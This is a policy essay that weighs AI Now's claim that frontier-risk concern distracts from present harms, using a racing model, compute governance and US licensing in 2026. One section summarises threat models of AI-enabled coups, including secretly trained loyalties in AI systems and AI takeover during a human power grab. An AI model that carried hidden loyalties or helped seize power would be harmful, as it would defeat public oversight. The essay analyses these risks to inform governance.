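The AI Now Institute discusses present harms as well as complaining about "hypothetical worlds". In the 2025 report, it draws on more than a decade of evidence about automated decisions in banking, hiring, policing and immigration enforcement. It cites New York's MyCity project, in which the city spent millions of dollars on AI that didn't deliver much. It also argues that AI shifts power towards those who deploy it "whether or not the technology even works well".

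To show that these harms deserve the attention that catastrophe gets, AI Now would have to compare what an hour of a legislator's time achieves on each. Suppose one law would almost certainly spare 200,000 people a wrongful loss of benefits. Another would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, either by one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 lives on average, or by one in 10 million, which saves 800. Nobody can currently tell which of these reductions the law would achieve, and people also disagree about how to weigh a death against a lost income, or whether to count future generations.

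Nvidia's share of the chip market is not part of this comparison. Concentration would matter if it changed how many people the harms reached or how well a law worked, but AI Now would then need evidence about those effects.

AI Now would probably reject the whole calculation. The probability of catastrophe is partly guesswork, while people who lose their benefits to a faulty system exist and have a claim on the government now. Many people who have thought carefully about tiny chances of enormous losses also distrust such calculations. But the objection would be equally strong if a hundred companies made AI chips, so the market data don't strengthen it.

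In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether attention is scarce in this way. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

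AI Now can reply that legislative attention and funding are scarce even if public worry isn't, since a parliament passes few laws on technology in a session and a foundation has a fixed budget. Reading a headline also takes a few seconds, whereas the catastrophe debate has gone on for years. Both objections to the study are fair, and counting bills, hearings or grants over time would test the claim better.

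The two kinds of harm are also less separate than either side suggests. The Center for American Progress cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which sorts the risks of the most capable models into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control over AI) and systemic risks (including mass job displacement). A government that followed that report would spend some of its time on AI Now's concerns.

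### Concentration and the race to release

In their 2023 guide, Vipra and Myers West argue that concentrated computing power gives cloud companies an incentive to protect their position by "racing to release products before they're ready". If they are right, concentration is a reason to worry more about frontier models, since people who use the frontier-risk framing fear, among other things, the careless release of a very capable model. The argument would change the explanation of the danger and perhaps the remedy, but it can't show that the danger is a distraction.

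It may also be wrong about the cause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

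In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning goes up by 1/μ for each unit it gives up, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

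s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 60 percent | 80 percent |

More teams make the race more dangerous, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from AI Now's claim. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which is that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

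AI Now's claim is stronger if it is about enmity. A company that already dominates a market has a lot to lose, so it may take risks that a smaller one wouldn't. If five teams merged into three and enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 33 percent. If the mergers also raised the stakes so that enmity doubled, the chance would instead rise to 67 percent. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope. That looks like a dominant company rushing to protect itself, as AI Now says, but Google rushed only after a new competitor appeared.

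The n in the formula is the number of teams building models. A single chip maker could supply and profit from every team in a crowded race, so the concentration of chip supply is weak evidence of how reckless the race is.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas the real leaders have changed places every few months and the losers have stayed in business. AI Now also has in mind everyday products, such as chatbots that give wrong answers, from which no company expects a disaster.

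Still, people inside the industry describe something like this race. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

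Armstrong and colleagues recommend such agreements as a way out of the race. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They argue that competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because subscribers then get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

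The complaint is unproven and relies largely on the executives' public statements, which may not amount to an agreement. But the suspicion behind it is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that most investment in new model versions only keeps companies level with their competitors, so a joint slowdown could save them a great deal of money while their customers paid the same subscription.

The lawsuit also exposes a conflict, because competition law is one of the main tools AI Now wants governments to use, and here it could stop companies from doing something that might make everyone safer. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, though Altman said the work needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

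AI Now could answer that the companies shouldn't be making this decision, together or separately. If a law set a minimum level of safety for all of them, none could get ahead by going below it, and they wouldn't need a private deal. This works perfectly in the racing model, provided the government can tell how safe each team is. It looks harder politically, since Huamani reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

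### Seizing power with AI

Having fewer developers might make the race to build AI safer, but it would also leave fewer people in control of very capable AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats this concentration as a frontier risk in its own right. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many coups fail because enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a would-be dictator might need very few human supporters.

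They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could secretly train loyalty to himself into systems that the army or government later uses. Or a small group could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to itself long enough to overpower everyone else.

All three get easier when one company is far ahead or when the government buys from a single supplier. Davidson et al. recommend that developers share access to their most capable systems with several parties and let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. AI Now could support most of these recommendations without changing any of its positions.

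A reader commenting on the forum post about *AI-enabled coups* suggested that an attempted human takeover would make a takeover by the AI more likely, because a person who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. This is only a forum comment, but the point is sensible, and it makes it harder to treat corporate power and runaway AI as competing concerns.

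AI Now would probably object that people can abuse power without superhuman AI. It describes officials using the AI systems of early 2025 to break up US federal agencies and go through citizens' data "under the guise of efficiency". It could say that the coup scenarios again direct attention to imaginary machines. If so, the two sides disagree about how capable AI will become. Both think it would be dangerous for a few people to have unchecked control over it.

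Anyone who takes frontier risk seriously therefore faces an awkward choice, because the racing model is mostly a reason to want fewer developers, while the danger of a coup is a reason to want more. Since concentration would help reduce one of these risks but add to the other, it can hardly be a general argument against concern about frontier risk.

### Few suppliers as a means of oversight

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, see the concentrated supply chain as an opportunity for governments. Governments can't easily control data, algorithms or finished models, because anyone can copy them, but AI chips are physical objects. Sellers can refuse to supply a customer, regulators can count the chips and the operations they perform, and large clusters use so much power that they are hard to hide. Very few companies design or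 make the chips, so a government has only those few to deal with.

A simple version would work through the cloud companies. When a customer rents enough chips for a very large training run, the cloud company checks who the customer is, as a bank does when someone opens an account, and reports the job to a regulator. The regulator can ask for safety tests before the run or the model's release. If the customer breaks the rules, the cloud company can stop renting it chips.

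Sastry and colleagues also discuss more drastic ideas, such as chips that can't connect into large clusters without permission. Another is to let training runs start only when several parties approve, much like the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person to open. They call these proposals speculative and think some might be justified only in extreme circumstances.

The two camps share much of their evidence, so that evidence is probably not what they disagree about. Vipra and Myers West took their projection about training costs and GDP from Heim. Their figures on the growth of compute come from a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla, Heim and others, who found that the compute used to train AI models doubled about every 21 months before deep learning and every 5.7 months afterwards. AI Now uses these numbers to show that only rich companies can keep up, while Heim uses the same trends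 to argue that regulators can keep watch.

Sastry and colleagues expected frontier models to need more and more compute, even as older capabilities became cheaper. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that applied only above that threshold would not have covered them. A regulator could instead look at a company's total compute use, which is still enormous for the leading developers. Sastry and colleagues admit that compute rules will also fail to cover small specialised models, including some trained on biological data.

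For AI Now, the most serious objection is that this kind of oversight makes the gatekeepers more important. If Google had to collect details of Anthropic's training runs for the government, it might learn still more about a customer that is also a rival. AI Now might also mention that five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, although another author is Bengio.

The authors anticipate much of this. They write that compute governance could "prop up the powerful" and that corporations may try to capture the regulators. They don't want cloud companies to decide who gets access, because those companies earn money by granting it. They also note that compute suppliers don't seem to have used their position for political ends so far, "though perhaps they will in the future".

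The proposal also doesn't require the market to stay as it is. A regulator could supervise six chip designers almost as easily as two, and a government that made Google separate its cloud from its AI laboratory would remove one conflict of interest without making any chips harder to track. Sastry and colleagues list moving computing power to more developers and more countries among the possible uses of their approach. Their approach needs a manageable number of suppliers, which is compatible with AI Now's aim of making those suppliers less powerful.

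### Rules that favour incumbents

The claim that frontier rules entrench incumbents is a prediction, so evidence can count against it. If it is right, we should expect the rules to cost newcomers more than they cost incumbents, fewer newcomers to reach the frontier after the rules take effect, and regulators to favor companies they already know.

The first of these depends on the compute threshold at which the rules begin to apply. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 7 percent of the $139 million that a training run of 10²⁶ operations might cost, but about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A newcomer that could barely afford such a run would notice the expense. A company like MiniMax, which spent about as much on a full year of research compute as that one run would cost, would fall below the threshold and pay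 nothing.

At the same prices, the lower threshold that Anthropic wants would cover training runs costing about $14 million, which many smaller companies can afford. AI Now could fairly describe this as an incumbent asking for rules that reach its competitors. Anthropic can answer that a higher threshold might exempt its own best models. Both points are true, and the effect on newcomers would depend on how much work the rules required.

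In 2026 the United States acquired something close to a licensing system without passing a law. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, set up a voluntary framework that lets officials examine a new model for up to thirty days before its public release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order disclaims any power to require a licence. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing requirement without authority from Congress.

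On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wider release by 8 July. The administration finished the framework in August but hasn't published it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result de facto licensing and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two count as one opinion, though he says experts across the political spectrum share that opinion.

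The first companies to suffer under this system were two of the strongest incumbents, which is evidence against the simple idea that big companies arrange frontier rules for their own benefit. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes the industry as "reeling" and reports that some in it would like a return to the kind of regulation President Biden introduced. This dissatisfaction is presumably also evidence that the companies have not captured their regulator.

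But a system that hurts incumbents at first can still favour them later. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that approvals depended on an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. When the rules are unclear, it helps to know the people who apply them, and OpenAI and Google know them much better than a start-up does. The order also provides for "trusted partners", and *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that this and other parts of the framework could become requirements in practice.

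Even a short delay to one developer's model could give its rivals a large advantage. Frontier models lose their share of revenue so quickly that a developer that has to wait thirty days while a rival goes ahead misses much of the time when its model is most valuable. Nobody gains if everyone waits equally long. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model and let through that of a competitor in which his family has invested, but gives no case of this happening.

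AI Now's best answer is that powerful companies and a government with wide discretion can do each other favours that the public can't see. This is a good argument for replacing secret rules with published ones, with appeals to a court, which the Center for American Progress also wants for frontier models. It is a weak argument for leaving the models unregulated, because a government with no safety rules could still favour its friends through contracts and export licences.

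No good evidence yet shows whether newcomers do worse under the framework. A researcher would need to know when each developer submitted its models and got approval, and which developers, if any, gave up. The government has that information. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, has sued to obtain records about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).
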